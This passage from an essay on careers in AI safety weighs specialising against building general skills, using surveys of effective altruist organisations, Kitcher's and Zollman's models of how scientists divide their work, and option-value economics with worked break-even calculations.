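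The mathematicians had also finished training when the shock came. A specialist already at the frontier could use the new results at once, but the graduate would still have to reach it, and the pace might have changed by the time she did. The study therefore supports established specialists staying in a fast-moving field more than it supports beginners entering one.

### Arriving while few people do the work

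Advocates of specialising now also argue that work is worth more while few people do it. The first researchers in a neglected area can choose the most important problems that are easy to make progress on and then train the people who follow. 80,000 Hours suggested similar explanations for the high discount rates in its 2018 survey. Some leaders might have expected the value of extra people to fall quickly as more joined, or thought that new staff would soon recruit and manage others.

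This argument is much stronger for people who can already do the work than for those who would have to start training now. In 2016, effective altruist organisations badly wanted web developers. A year later, when 80,000 Hours asked what effective altruism overall would need more of, nobody chose web development, although eight people still wanted it for their own organisations. The staff thought the skills that scored low had generally done so because plenty of people in the community already had them, and in some cases because organisations had just hired. Someone who could already build websites in 2016 would have been very useful, but someone who enrolled on a course after reading that year's survey might have finished just as demand fell.

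The graduate is between these two people. She has an offer from a research group that presumably expects her to be useful fairly soon, so she might still arrive early. An undergraduate who planned a doctorate in the same method would be betting that few others had the same plan.

### Fallbacks and early warnings

Specialising is less risky if the skill is also in demand outside AI safety. 80,000 Hours lists information security as a specialist skill partly because it worries that someone will steal advanced AI systems, but businesses badly want that skill too. It lists applied mathematics because many other fields use it, and economics partly for its general methods. A person who trained in any of these for AI safety and then changed her mind would have little trouble finding other work. Spending those years in consulting as a hedge might have given her very little extra protection.

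However, a fallback mostly protects the person's income. A security engineer who leaves AI safety for a bank still has an income, but AI safety has lost an engineer. To judge a speciality as a hedge, she would have to ask how much good she could do for AI safety if that speciality stopped mattering. Knowledge of a single interpretability method does badly on this test, while information security does well because AI systems would need protection whether companies or governments were in charge.

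Specialists may also get the quicker feedback that Ngo described, because researchers often don't publish failed experiments but do tell their colleagues about them. If three people in the graduate's group had each tried to apply the method to a larger model and given up, she would hear about it over lunch, while a manager elsewhere might not find out until somebody wrote a critical paper a year later. She could use that year to look for something better. This partly answers the worry that specialists are the most exposed to a reversal.

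### Why specialists stay too long

She would benefit from the warning only if she acted on it, and she might be slow to. By then, she would have spent years on the method, her friends would work on it and other people would know her for it. Time and money she can't recover shouldn't affect her decision, but they often do. She would also find it hard to tell this mistake from a good reason to stay. If she is five times as productive with the old method as she would be with a new one, she should stay until she thinks the old method is less than a fifth as promising as the new one. But she would be making that estimate herself, and she would strongly want it to be high.

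A small follow-up to the 2018 survey provides some evidence about this. 80,000 Hours had found that leaders of effective altruist organisations strongly favoured donations to improve the long-term future or build the movement, but worried that it had asked too many people who worked on those things. So it asked people who worked on global poverty or animal welfare to compare the same four funds, and 11 rated all four. About half thought the fund for their own cause was best, and about half preferred one of the funds the leaders had favoured. In the main survey, nobody who worked on the long-term future or on building the movement thought work on poverty or animals was equally cost-effective.

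Many of these people presumably joined a cause because they already believed in it, so their answers don't show that their jobs changed their judgement. About half of the small group rated someone else's cause above their own, which is encouraging, but they were comparing donations and none had to give up a job. The staff who ran the survey also considered whether the leaders might hold their views for bad reasons. They raised the possibility that full-time staff, and anyone who hopes to lead the movement's thinking, benefit from accepting ideas that make the movement look daring or original.

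There is also evidence that people in this community change their minds. According to a 2017 survey report for 80,000 Hours, most of the leaders, including the report's writer, first focused on global development or animal welfare and only later came to favour the long-term future. But their example may make switching look easier than it would be for a specialist researcher, because a manager who changes cause can keep most of her skills, while a researcher who gives up the method she is known for cannot.

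### What employers lack now

The limited recent evidence about employers favours generalists. In the May 2026 interview that Qureshi summarised, Todd said that 80,000 Hours had asked organisations it considers impactful what they were shortest of. Many named operations, which he took to include management, human resources, accounting and finding offices. He called communications another huge bottleneck and saw a huge need for people in policy and government, but said that more technical researchers would still be great. In its guide, 80,000 Hours adds that many promising ideas in AI safety research lack engineers to implement them.

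Todd gave no figures, and this sort of survey probably understates the need for specialists. In 2018, 80,000 Hours asked respondents what their own organisations needed and then what effective altruism as a whole needed. Their answers were quite different:

| Kind of talent | Chosen for own organisation | Chosen for effective altruism as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 20 | 21 |
| Management | 20 | 17 |
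| Generalist researchers | 19 | 14 |
| Technical expertise in AI | 11 | 19 |
| Government and policy experts | 7 | 23 |

Policy experts ranked near the bottom of this group when people thought about their own organisations, and at the top when they thought about the whole community. A director soon notices if nobody is running the payroll, but she has less reason to notice that a ministry has no AI expert or that nobody has started a promising line of research, because fixing those gaps wouldn't be her job.

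A shortage also depends on who has already applied. Philosophers came last in the 2018 survey, and the staff thought this was because the community already had a glut of them. If AI safety attracts many would-be researchers and few accountants, employers will report a shortage of accountants, even if they think the best researchers contribute more. Those reports still help the graduate judge how much difference she would make by joining. If she would be equally good at both jobs, the shortage of people who can run organisations is a reason to take the second offer for the good she could do now, regardless of its value as a hedge.

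### Demand in five years

Current shortages of general or specialist skills don't reliably predict future ones. Communications came near the bottom of the lists in 2017 and 2018, but Todd called it a huge bottleneck in 2026. Operations rose from the middle of the list to the top in one year. Demand for policy expertise has been steadier. Respondents named it most often as a need of the whole community in both 2017 and 2018, and Todd was still asking for it in 2026. Some of these changes may have occurred because 80,000 Hours asked different organisations. Even so, demand for general skills seems to have been at least as unstable as demand for specialist ones. Generalists have the advantage that an accountant or press officer, for example, can work elsewhere and improve her skills until AI safety organisations need her again.

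A speciality can still be a good choice if demand for it eventually falls. Around 2015, 80,000 Hours told many readers to learn to code. The number of software developers in the United States then grew from about 1.35 million to 2.08 million by 2024. The organisation now considers the same advice much more doubtful, because AI can do many short coding tasks and employers seem to be hiring fewer of the most junior engineers. But anyone who followed it in 2015 had most of a decade to use a skill that probably took only a year or two to learn.

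The graduate could make the same comparison before choosing. She could ask the interpretability group how long its last recruit took to produce work the others relied on. If it was four months, the method would only have to stay useful for a year or two to justify her training. If it was three years, she would be guessing what AI safety will need in 2029, and she would have contributed nothing before then.

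## The case for spreading specialists across the field

Both views so far assume that each person has to hedge for herself. But if what matters is whether advanced AI turns out to be safe, it makes no difference who does the useful work. A field of a thousand people could put some on interpretability, some on information security and some on regulation, and train each of them as deeply as possible. The field would then be ready for several futures, even if hardly anyone in it was ready for more than one, and nobody would have to stay a generalist in case priorities changed.

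In a 2020 conversation with Koehler and colleagues, Todd asked what effective altruism should look like in ten years. He thought 10,000 experts in many different areas that might turn out to matter would be more useful than 10,000 McKinsey consultants, but added that, more seriously, he would want some of both. He evidently thought the answer was different for a community than for individuals, whom he advised to start with general skills.

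In 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord made a related argument in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. He thinks uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive matters for individual plans, and even more for the field's joint portfolio of work. If transformative AI arrives soon, the most useful people will be those who can already deal with today's companies and government. If it arrives late, they may be people who are now starting a doctorate, a book or a new field of research. The field as a whole can prepare for both possibilities, which one person can hardly do.

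Ord gives AI governance as his example of a slow project that succeeded. He writes that when he met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by the term. Hundreds of people now work on it, and governments want their help. Ord chose this success in hindsight, and other people presumably spent those ten years on fields that came to nothing. On the portfolio view, we should expect such failures, and the successes can still justify them.

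### Ten researchers and two methods

Philosophers of science have studied a more exact version of the problem. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and test their guesses with toy models. Everyone agrees that crystallography is more likely to work, so all the chemists rationally choose it. They never find the structure, because only guesswork would have succeeded.

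To see what they should have done, Kitcher gave each method a curve that relates its chance of success to the number of people using it. In his simplest version, the chance with *n* people is

*p* × (1 − *e*^(−*kn*))

where *p* is the most the method can offer however many people use it, and *k* is how quickly it responds to extra effort. The first few people help a lot and later ones help less.

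Suppose there are ten chemists, *p* is 0.5 for crystallography and 0.3 for guesswork, and *k* is 0.3 for both. Kitcher assumed for simplicity that the two methods can't both work, so their chances add up:

| Using crystallography | Using guesswork | Chance of finding the structure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 47.5% |
| 9 | 1 | 54.4% |
| 7 | 3 | 61.7% |
| 6 | 4 | 62.7% |
| 5 | 5 | 62.1% |

The best split is six and four. In general, if *N* people are available, the best number to put on the more promising method is

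(*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*

which comes to 5.85 here. A tenth crystallographer adds less than one percentage point, but the same chemist would add nearly eight by working alone on guesswork. With this *k*, crystallography would have to be about fifteen times as promising as guesswork before it was best to put all ten people on it. The result doesn't depend on the assumption that only one method can work. If their chances were independent, six and four would still beat ten and none, by 54% to 48%.

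The chemists asked which method was most likely to work, when they should have asked where one more person would add most. Career advice that ranks problems or agendas can lead readers to make the same mistake, unless they also know how many people are already working on each.

Kitcher then replaced the chemists with selfish ones who care only about winning a prize. Everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. If all ten use crystallography, each has a 4.75% chance of the prize, and the first to switch to guesswork has a 7.8% chance. With the numbers above, the chemists stop switching when seven use crystallography and three use guesswork, which is almost the best split. So a community of people who want credit may do better than one whose members all do what looks most promising.

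### When it is better to concentrate

Some work achieves little until enough people are doing it. Kitcher's second curve rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off. If each method needs all ten chemists to reach its full potential, an even split lowers the chance of success from 50% to 40%, because neither group is large enough. A field with one researcher on each of fifty agendas could have the same problem despite its diversity.

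Spreading out is also less attractive when one option is clearly better or quick results are worth a lot. Kitcher showed this with two rival theories, one of which is true. Suppose theory A has a 55% chance of being true, and having everyone work on a single theory is worth 100 if that theory is true and −100 if it is false. Putting everyone on A is then worth 10 on average. Suppose also that splitting people between the theories would settle the question half the time, and that settling it this way would be worth 60, since only some of them would have been developing the true theory. Splitting is then worth 30 on average, so it is better. But if A has an 80% chance of being true, putting everyone on it is worth 60 on average, and splitting is still worth 30.

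The portfolio argument is strongest when several agendas look about equally promising and the field has enough people to staff them and enough time to benefit from what those people learn. Someone who thinks one approach is far ahead, or that only a couple of years remain, could accept Kitcher's mathematics and still want most people working on the same approach.

### Settling too early

Kitcher's chemists know each method's prospects from the start, but researchers usually have to learn them by trying the methods. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, Zollman (2009) studied how a community can go wrong while it does this. His example is stomach ulcers. In 1954, a gastroenterologist called Palmer published a study of more than 1,000 patients in which he found no bacteria living in the stomach. He had used a stain that doesn't show the relevant bacterium well. Most researchers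 gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers and worked on stomach acid instead. About thirty years later, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the bacterial theory, and they went on to win a Nobel Prize for it.

Zollman built a simulation with the same structure. Each scientist chooses between two methods, one of which succeeds slightly more often. The scientists start with random opinions about both. In every round, each scientist makes 1,000 attempts with the method they currently think is better, then updates their opinions using their own results and those of any colleagues whose work they can see. After 10,000 rounds, Zollman checked whether everyone had settled on the better method.

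He compared a ring, in which each scientist sees the work of two neighbours, with a network in which everyone sees everyone's work. The ring got the right answer more often. In the fully connected network, a run of bad luck with the better method could lead everyone to drop it, and then nobody produced the evidence that would have corrected the mistake. In the ring, the misleading results spread slowly enough for someone to keep trying the better method.

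Stubbornness had a similar effect. When Zollman gave the scientists very strong initial opinions, the fully connected network did best, because they shared all their results but didn't give up after the first disappointing result. When they were both stubborn and poorly connected, they often failed to agree. He concluded that diversity benefits a community only for a time, and that the community has to be able to abandon it.

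The evidence is too weak to conclude that AI safety researchers should stop reading each other's work. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) re-examined Zollman's result about sparse networks. How much such networks help depends on the details of the simulation, and a real community can rarely tell which details match its own case. It is also disputed whether the ulcer story shows that sharing results widely does harm. The more general claim that temporary diversity helps groups solve problems has better support. According to *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, many of the things that help groups solve problems, including individual inertia and noisy communication, work by keeping the group exploring different solutions for longer.

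This is a reason to think better of the specialist who stays too long. If a respected group publishes a disappointing result about the graduate's interpretability method, most people who use it will probably hear within days, and many may leave. Leaving with them might be better for her career, but the field could be better off if a few people stayed for another year to check whether the test was a good one. Kitcher gives the example of Alexander du Toit, who kept developing continental drift theory in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown that drift was impossible. Du Toit may have been unreasonable, but geology benefited from his work.

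### Where people in AI safety work

People in AI safety work on many methods, but they seem to be spread very unevenly across them. *A genealogy of AI safety* links about 115 organisations to 17 directions, including interpretability, forecasting and governance. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work "in some sense" on iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model's outputs until it behaves better. Most of them are in the AI companies' own training teams. The review estimates 10 to 50 for unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. These figures are rough because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry.

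The review's companion website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), lists 24 agendas that address the difficulty of specifying human values, but only six that address the tendency of goal-directed systems to resist being corrected or shut down. However, this count gives a project with two staff the same weight as one with hundreds.

Published papers are also concentrated. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* counts safety papers at three large machine-learning conferences, and finds that their share of accepted papers rose more than 25-fold between 2019 and 2026. The totals for some of the areas are:

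| Area | Papers |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 |
| Training models to behave as intended | 457 |
| Robustness to hostile inputs | 298 |
| Red-teaming (attacking models to find their faults) | 286 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of goal-directed systems) | 27 |
| Policy and governance | 26 |
| Control (using AI safely even if it is trying to cause harm) | 9 |

Conference papers are a poor guide to some of this work because policy researchers have little reason to submit to machine-learning conferences, and researchers in some areas may prefer to publish online. The paper counts therefore don't show that interpretability has 73 times as many researchers as control, though interpretability does not seem neglected. The portfolio argument gives the graduate a reason to specialise, but not necessarily in the most popular area. She should find out how many other people use her method.

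There seems to be no comparable public breakdown of funding by agenda. Ord raises the same difficulty in Forethought's essay. He suspects that people already working on AI risk do too little work that would take five years or more to pay off, but he isn't sure, because the full portfolio is hard to know. This makes Kitcher's advice hard to follow in practice, since someone can't tell where she would add most without knowing where others already work.

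Counting people can also miss the risks they share. According to Arb Research, the case for iterative alignment rests on many assumptions, such as that models will find it hard to deceive people at the first attempt. About 500 people do this work across rival companies, but much of it could lose its value at once if that assumption is false. Two agendas hedge each other only if they would fail for different reasons. The graduate's method and a rival interpretability method might both fail if researchers lost access to the insides of the most advanced models, whereas a specialist in drafting regulation would be largely unaffected.

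### What pushes people together

Kitcher describes a philosopher-monarch who can assign scientists to methods. Nobody in AI safety has that power, but a large funder comes closest. Open Philanthropy (2025), since renamed Coefficient Giving, listed 21 research areas in its call for technical proposals. It starred its favourites and marked others with a dagger to show that they would face a high bar. It encouraged applicants who were considering several areas to avoid those with daggers and ideally choose a starred one.

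A list of 21 areas is fairly broad, and a funder who knows that an area is crowded can help by sending people elsewhere. But the stars reflect one organisation's judgement. If that organisation is wrong about an area, many applicants will make the same mistake, including some who would have chosen differently without its advice.

Training programmes may have a similar effect. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* includes the view that most AI safety fellowships act as internship programmes for the AI companies. If so, trainees have good reason to learn whatever those companies want now. The companies may not direct their researchers very closely, however. Arb Research quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that he rarely gets to decide what anyone works on, because researchers work on what they want. Even so, researchers who read the same papers and admire the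 same people could easily crowd into one area without being told to.

People can also neglect work that most of them would agree should be done. In the conversation that Koehler and colleagues published, Todd discussed work on conditions that make many disasters more likely, such as war between great powers. He said that many people who prioritise the long-term future thought this work might reasonably get about 10% of their community's resources, but that it was getting much less than a couple of percent. One reason he gave was that most of them didn't consider it the top priority. As with Kitcher's chemists, if everyone works on their own first choice, nobody works on something that everyone ranks fourth.

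Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that a good division of labour depends on institutions inside and outside science, not only on something like an invisible hand. In AI safety, a useful institution might be as simple as a yearly count of who works on what. A funder could also reserve some money for agendas that its staff think will probably fail.

### Who backs the long shots

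When six of the ten chemists use crystallography and four use guesswork, crystallography has a 58% chance of failing to find the structure and guesswork has a 79% chance. In a well-hedged field, most people may have to expect their own agenda to fail.

Someone who cares only about the result loses nothing by choosing guesswork, because a fourth guesser adds more to the chance of success than a seventh crystallographer would. But she has only one career, and if guesswork fails, she will be competing for jobs with people whose method worked. Employers may not give her credit for having made a sensible choice. Zollman describes the resulting temptation as a free-rider problem. Everyone learns from the person who tries the unpromising method, but only that person takes the career risk, so each researcher would prefer that someone else do it.

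A prize draws some of Kitcher's selfish chemists to the long shot, because fewer people would share the prize if it succeeded. AI safety has no obvious equivalent. If a disaster never happens, people may not know whose work prevented it, or whether it would have happened at all. Employers and funders could instead make failure less damaging for researchers, for example by promising a year's salary to people whose research agenda ends, or by valuing a careful negative result when they hire.

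Differences in talent and interest, which Kitcher left out of his model, should also make it easier to spread people out. If the graduate is unusually good at an unfashionable method, she may gain more from using it than she loses by giving up the popular one. The argument is less persuasive as advice to someone with no savings and no particular talent for the unfashionable method. A senior researcher with a secure job could take the same risk with much less to lose.

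### Who moves after a reversal

Suppose the six crystallographers learn after three years that their method can't work. The four guessers are then very valuable, because they know the surviving method and can teach it. But the field still has six people with the wrong training. Kitcher mentions that the difficulty of retraining may stop scientists from distributing themselves well across fields. A portfolio spares some of the field from having to retrain, but it doesn't make retraining easier for the rest.

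People may also stay on a crowded method because leaving it alone would lower their own chances of success. Suppose that each method needs four people to reach its full potential and one person can do very little, as on Kitcher's second curve. If all ten selfish chemists use crystallography, each has a 5% chance of the prize. Anyone who switched to guesswork alone would have a 4.7% chance, so nobody switches. But if two switched together, each would have a 7.5% chance. A laboratory director who took three students with her would raise the community's chance of success from 50% to 80%. Kitcher concluded that a certain amount of "local autocracy" can make a scientific community more flexible.

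The field needs only some people to be ready to change research areas, provided others can recognise when a new team is necessary, raise the money, persuade good researchers to join and manage them while they are still learning. These are mostly general skills, although using them well requires enough knowledge of the research to make good choices. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* includes the view that attracting experienced people who can start and lead organisations is much more important than training more junior people.

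The graduate's second offer would only start her on that path, since researchers are unlikely to follow a 25-year-old out of a failing agenda unless she can fund them or they already trust her judgement. If priorities rarely reverse, the field will need only a few people who can lead researchers out of a failing agenda, and could fill most of its other posts with specialists.

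## When keeping options open is worth the cost

Whether keeping options open is worthwhile depends on how likely priorities are to reverse, and on how much the graduate could still do afterwards with each kind of training. In the 1970s, economists studied the similar problem of whether to build on land that nobody could restore afterwards.

### What waiting is worth

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher considered a planner who can develop a piece of land now, develop it later or leave it alone. She can't undo development, and she doesn't yet know how its benefits will compare with those of leaving the land alone. Analysts commonly replaced such uncertain benefits with their averages and chose the plan with the highest total. Arrow and Fisher showed that this makes planners too ready to build now if better information will arrive before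 the later decision, because only a planner who hasn't built yet can use that information.

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result, using the example of a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. People also seem to behave roughly as he said they should. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, gave subjects a series of investment choices and found strong support for Henry's claim that people who expect to learn more before their next choice will commit less now.

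The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a book on cost-benefit analysis, contains a worked example about a forest. Keeping the forest for good is worth 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it doesn't. Keeping it for now and converting it to farmland later is worth 140 in both cases. If the two outcomes are equally likely and the owner has to fix her whole plan today, keeping the forest for good is worth 190 on average, which is better than the 140 from converting it later. But if she can wait until she learns whether the forest is valuable, she will keep it if it is and convert it if it isn't. That is worth 230 on average, so the option value is 40.

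In general, if *A* and *B* are the uncertain values of the two things she could do later, and E stands for the average,

option value = E[max(*A*, *B*)] − max(E[*A*], E[*B*])

*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) shows that the value of keeping an option open can never be negative. This value doesn't depend on disliking risk, so even someone who cares only about average outcomes should take it into account.

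Option value doesn't always justify waiting. If clearing the forest today were worth 200, an owner who ignored the coming news would clear it, because 200 is more than 190. She would do better to wait and get 230. If clearing it today were worth 250, she shouldn't wait. Irreversibility counts against an action, but the benefits of acting at once can outweigh it. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that Arrow and Fisher never denied this.

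The 40 disappears if the news comes after the owner has to make her final choice, or if it wouldn't change what she does. For example, if the less valuable forest were worth 150 instead of 60, she would keep it whatever she learned. She also gains nothing from news she can't act on, perhaps because she has signed a contract to preserve the forest. Likewise, general skills have option value for the graduate only if she learns about a reversal while she still has time to respond, the reversal changes which work is best for her, and she is able and willing to switch.

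Even then, waiting has drawbacks. Bernanke (1980) concluded in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* that firms should make an irreversible investment only when putting it off would cost more than they expect the new information to be worth. The OECD describes climate policy as a case where both choices are partly irreversible. A government can't recover money spent on cutting emissions, but if it waits for better science, it may not be able to reverse the warming in the meantime.

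The graduate's problem is more like climate policy than like the forest. If she specialises and her method fails, she can't get those years back, and her training may be hard to convert to other uses, like the fishing fleet in the OECD's example. But if she builds general skills and the method succeeds, she can't recover the research she missed. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, points out that reversibility is a matter of degree, and that delay often reduces the benefits of acting and sometimes means missing the chance.

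There is little evidence about how large option values are in practice. According to the OECD, a study of forests in Costa Rica found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but that this mattered much less than getting the ordinary estimates of the forests' value right. A survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa found a much larger effect. People seemed willing to pay much less for an immediate clean-up because they would lose the chance to learn more first, although the survey had only 158 respondents. Neither result shows how much flexibility is worth to the graduate, but the Costa Rican study suggests that she could worry a lot about keeping her options open and still go wrong by misjudging how good each job is.

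### When only starting brings the news

In the forest example, the owner learns about the forest without clearing any of it. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning, because the information doesn't depend on development. Biologists, for example, can study the medicinal uses of a region's plants without anyone building there. This kind of learning strengthens the case for waiting. Fisher and Hanemann contrast it with dependent learning, where people can find out what they need to know only by going ahead. An oil company has to drill some exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the California coast. Dependent learning strengthens the case for going ahead at least in part.

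Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, worked out how far this can go. In their main model, a project passes through a series of stages. Each stage costs money and reveals more about the final benefit. The sponsor can stop at any point, but gets nothing unless the project is finished. Let *C* be the expected cost of finishing, *μ* the benefit the sponsor currently expects and *σ* the standard deviation of that benefit, which measures how uncertain it is. The sponsor should continue if

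*C* ≤ E[*Y* | *Y* ≥ *μ*]

where *Y* is a normally distributed variable with a mean of zero and standard deviation *σ*. The right-hand side is the average of all the values of *Y* that are at least as large as *μ*.

Suppose a sponsor expects finishing a project to cost 10. If the benefit is certain, it must be at least 10 to justify continuing. If the benefit's standard deviation is 5, an expected benefit of about 7.9 is enough. At a standard deviation of 10, about 3 is enough, and at 12.5 she should continue even if the expected benefit is zero. Uncertainty lowers the threshold because she can abandon the project if the early stages go badly, losing only what she has spent so far, but she keeps the whole benefit if it turns out to be unexpectedly large. The exact figures assume that uncertainty shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost, but greater uncertainty also makes continuing more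 attractive in a more general analysis.

The two results don't conflict, because they are about different sources of uncertainty. *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, a study of irreversible projects that take time to complete, finds a similar difference between two kinds of uncertainty about cost. A firm learns how much work a project needs only by doing it, but the price of materials changes whether or not the firm has started. These two kinds of uncertainty affect the firm's investment decision very differently.

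### Which case fits a career in AI safety

Nobody seems to have applied this distinction to careers in AI safety, but some of it carries over easily. The graduate would hear about a government takeover or a new kind of model in either job, so Arrow and Fisher's case fits her uncertainty about priorities better, and it gives her some reason to stay flexible.

Roberts and Weitzman's case applies to her uncertainty about her own abilities, because she can judge them only by doing the work. The more uncertain she is, the stronger her reason to start, as long as she is willing to stop.

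Her uncertainty about the method itself is harder to classify. For the field, the learning is dependent, because somebody has to use the method for anyone to learn whether it works. A funder therefore has a reason to pay for an early test even if the method is unlikely to work. But if the graduate turns down the offer, the group will probably hire someone else, and she can read the results, though later than an insider would. The learning is then mostly independent for her. If the method were so neglected that nobody would test it without her, she would be in the same position as the funder.

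Malamud's evidence about students could not support the general-skills view, because his students were learning mainly what suited them. The economic theory does support it, but only if the news comes in time and the hedge doesn't require giving up too much. Leaving a forest alone keeps it available for later use, whereas a graduate who builds general skills spends years she could have used to specialise.

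She may also be able to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Fisher and Hanemann note that the right amount of development depends on how much of it people must do to learn something. If a few weeks on a trial project would teach her most of what she needs to know about her fit, she could do that first, then choose between the offers based mainly on her view of priorities.

The theory is less definite about choices that mix the two options. Arrow and Fisher's planner either develops the land or doesn't, but the graduate could take an interpretability job that involves a lot of ordinary software engineering. According to *Information and the concept of option value*, some standard conclusions need changing when development can be partial. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the case for flexibility holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but can fail when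 people are very reluctant to trade benefits now for benefits later.

### Todd's two scenarios

Todd suggested a simpler way to compare the options in his 2020 conversation with Koehler and colleagues. He imagined someone twenty years from now, in a world where today's priorities have either turned out to be right or given way to a new one, which he called "cause X". He then asked how much better placed a specialist would be than a generalist in the first case, and how much worse placed in the second. Halfway through, he admitted that this was hard to follow. It is easier as an inequality. If *q* is the chance of a reversal, specialising is better when

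(1 − *q*) × (specialist's lead if priorities hold) > *q* × (generalist's lead if they change)

Suppose a specialist achieves 10 if priorities hold, but only 3 if her old work becomes worthless and she has to start on something else. A generalist achieves 6 in either case. (These values are invented.) The specialist's lead is 4 if priorities hold, and the generalist's lead is 3 if they change, so the two choices are equally good when

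4(1 − *q*) = 3*q*

which gives *q* = 4/7, or about 57%. The graduate should specialise unless she thinks a reversal is more likely than that.

The break-even chance depends heavily on the assumed numbers. If specialist training teaches enough general research skill that she could still achieve 5 after a reversal, the break-even chance rises to 80%. Ngo's view that a doctorate mainly teaches people how to do research therefore matters a lot to the choice. But if a generalist could achieve 8 whether or not a reversal happens, the break-even chance falls to 29%.

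Todd thought many of the careers 80,000 Hours recommended had good backup options, and said this was one reason the organisation hadn't worried more about recommending them despite its uncertainty about causes. In the inequality, a good backup raises what the specialist can achieve after a reversal, and so does a speciality that is relevant to many risks. Koehler's example was expertise in preventing war between great powers, and Todd agreed that even people who are very unsure which risk matters most might do well to specialise in something like that.

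So far, the specialist's old work has become worthless after the reversal. Todd also considered the case where a new problem becomes more pressing while the old one stays as important as before. He pointed out that being able to switch hardly matters if the new problem is only slightly better to work on. In the example, the specialist can continue her old work and still achieve 10. The generalist will do more good only if each unit of the new work is worth more than 10/6, or about 1.7, times as much as a unit of the old. If it is worth twice as much, the generalist achieves 12.

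The specialist can switch too, but she is only half as good as the generalist at the new work, so she should stay where she is until it is worth more than 10/3, or about 3.3 times, as much as the old. The break-even chances are then:

| Value of new work compared with old | Specialist achieves | Generalist achieves | Break-even chance that the new problem appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 10 | 9 | None: specialising is always better |
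| 2 times | 10 | 12 | 67% |
| 3 times | 10 | 18 | 33% |
| 5 times | 15 | 30 | 21% |

General skills are therefore worth little as a hedge against small improvements in priorities, however often they happen. They are worth much more as a hedge against a rare discovery that some other work is several times as valuable. Someone who estimates *q* by counting how often the field's priorities have changed could easily overestimate the value of general skills, because many of those changes may have left the old work nearly as useful as the new.

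### The same choice in years

Few people can say whether a generalist would achieve 6 or 8 in Todd's comparison, so it may be easier to think in years. Suppose that it takes three years to become a specialist, and that the graduate will learn in year 3 whether priorities have reversed. As a specialist, she can then work until the window closes, but if priorities have reversed she has to retrain for *r* years first. As a generalist, she spends the first three years on general skills and then needs only two years to specialise in whatever matters by then.

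If the window is *W* years long, they get the following numbers of years of specialist work:

| | Priorities hold | Priorities reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | *W* − 3 | *W* − 3 − *r*, or none if this is negative |
| Generalist | *W* − 5 | *W* − 5 |

With a ten-year window and four years of retraining, the specialist gets seven years if priorities hold and three if they reverse. The generalist gets five in either case. Each leads by two years in one scenario, so they break even when the chance of a reversal is 50%.

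More generally, the specialist's lead is two years if priorities hold, and the generalist's is *r* − 2 years if they reverse. As long as the window is long enough for the specialist to finish retraining, the choices are equally good when

2(1 − *q*) = *q*(*r* − 2)

so the break-even chance is *q* = 2/*r*. With a ten-year window, it is 100% if retraining takes two years, 67% if it takes three and 50% if it takes four.

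The 2 in this formula is the number of years the generalist needs to specialise after the news. If she needed only one year, and the specialist still needed four to retrain, the break-even chance would be 25%. The value of hedging therefore depends on how much faster a generalist can take up a new speciality than someone who already has a different one. If the specialist can retrain in two years, the same time the generalist needs, the specialist is never behind and hedging can't help, however likely a reversal is. The graduate could get a better idea of these times by asking people who have changed research areas within the field how long they took to do good work in the new one, and asking the same of people who came from management or software engineering.

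### When the window is short

Until the window is quite short, its length makes no difference to the break-even chance. Ten extra years would give both people ten more years of work, whether or not priorities reversed. The length begins to matter only when the window closes before a specialist could finish retraining:

| Retraining time | 5-year window | 6-year window | 7-year window | 10- or 20-year window |
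|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 years | 100% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 4 years | 100% | 67% | 50% | 50% |
| 6 years | 100% | 67% | 50% | 33% |

With a six-year window and a four-year retraining time, the specialist gets three years of work if priorities hold and none if they reverse. The generalist gets one year in either case. The specialist's lead is still two years if priorities hold, but the generalist's lead after a reversal has shrunk to one, so the break-even chance of a reversal rises from 50% to 67%. With a five-year window, the generalist finishes training just as the window closes and gets no work done in either case, so the specialist can't do worse.

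A specialist with a short window has no time to recover from a mistake, but a generalist has no time to use her flexibility either. Someone who thinks the window may close in five or six years therefore has a good reason to start specialising, even if a reversal is fairly likely. Someone who expects it to last between seven and twenty years can worry less about its exact length and concentrate on how long it would take her to retrain.

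In the 2020 conversation, Todd described a similar pattern in a model of when to give money away. In the model, donors who think the next hundred years are unusually important should give a couple of percent of their money each year, only slightly more than donors willing to wait much longer should give. Donors who think this of the next ten years should give about 10%. Todd expected career capital to work the same way, with urgency making a large difference only when people believe the critical period is very close.

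The value of general skills also depends on when the graduate learns of a reversal. They help mainly if the news comes when a specialist would have finished most of her training but a generalist would still have time to choose. If the graduate learned of the reversal after one year of specialising, she could begin a new three-year training and finish in year 4, and someone who had spent that first year on general skills could not do much better. If the news came in year 8 of a ten-year window, a generalist would already have specialised in the old work, and the window would have closed by the time she had retrained for two years.

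### What the comparison in years leaves out

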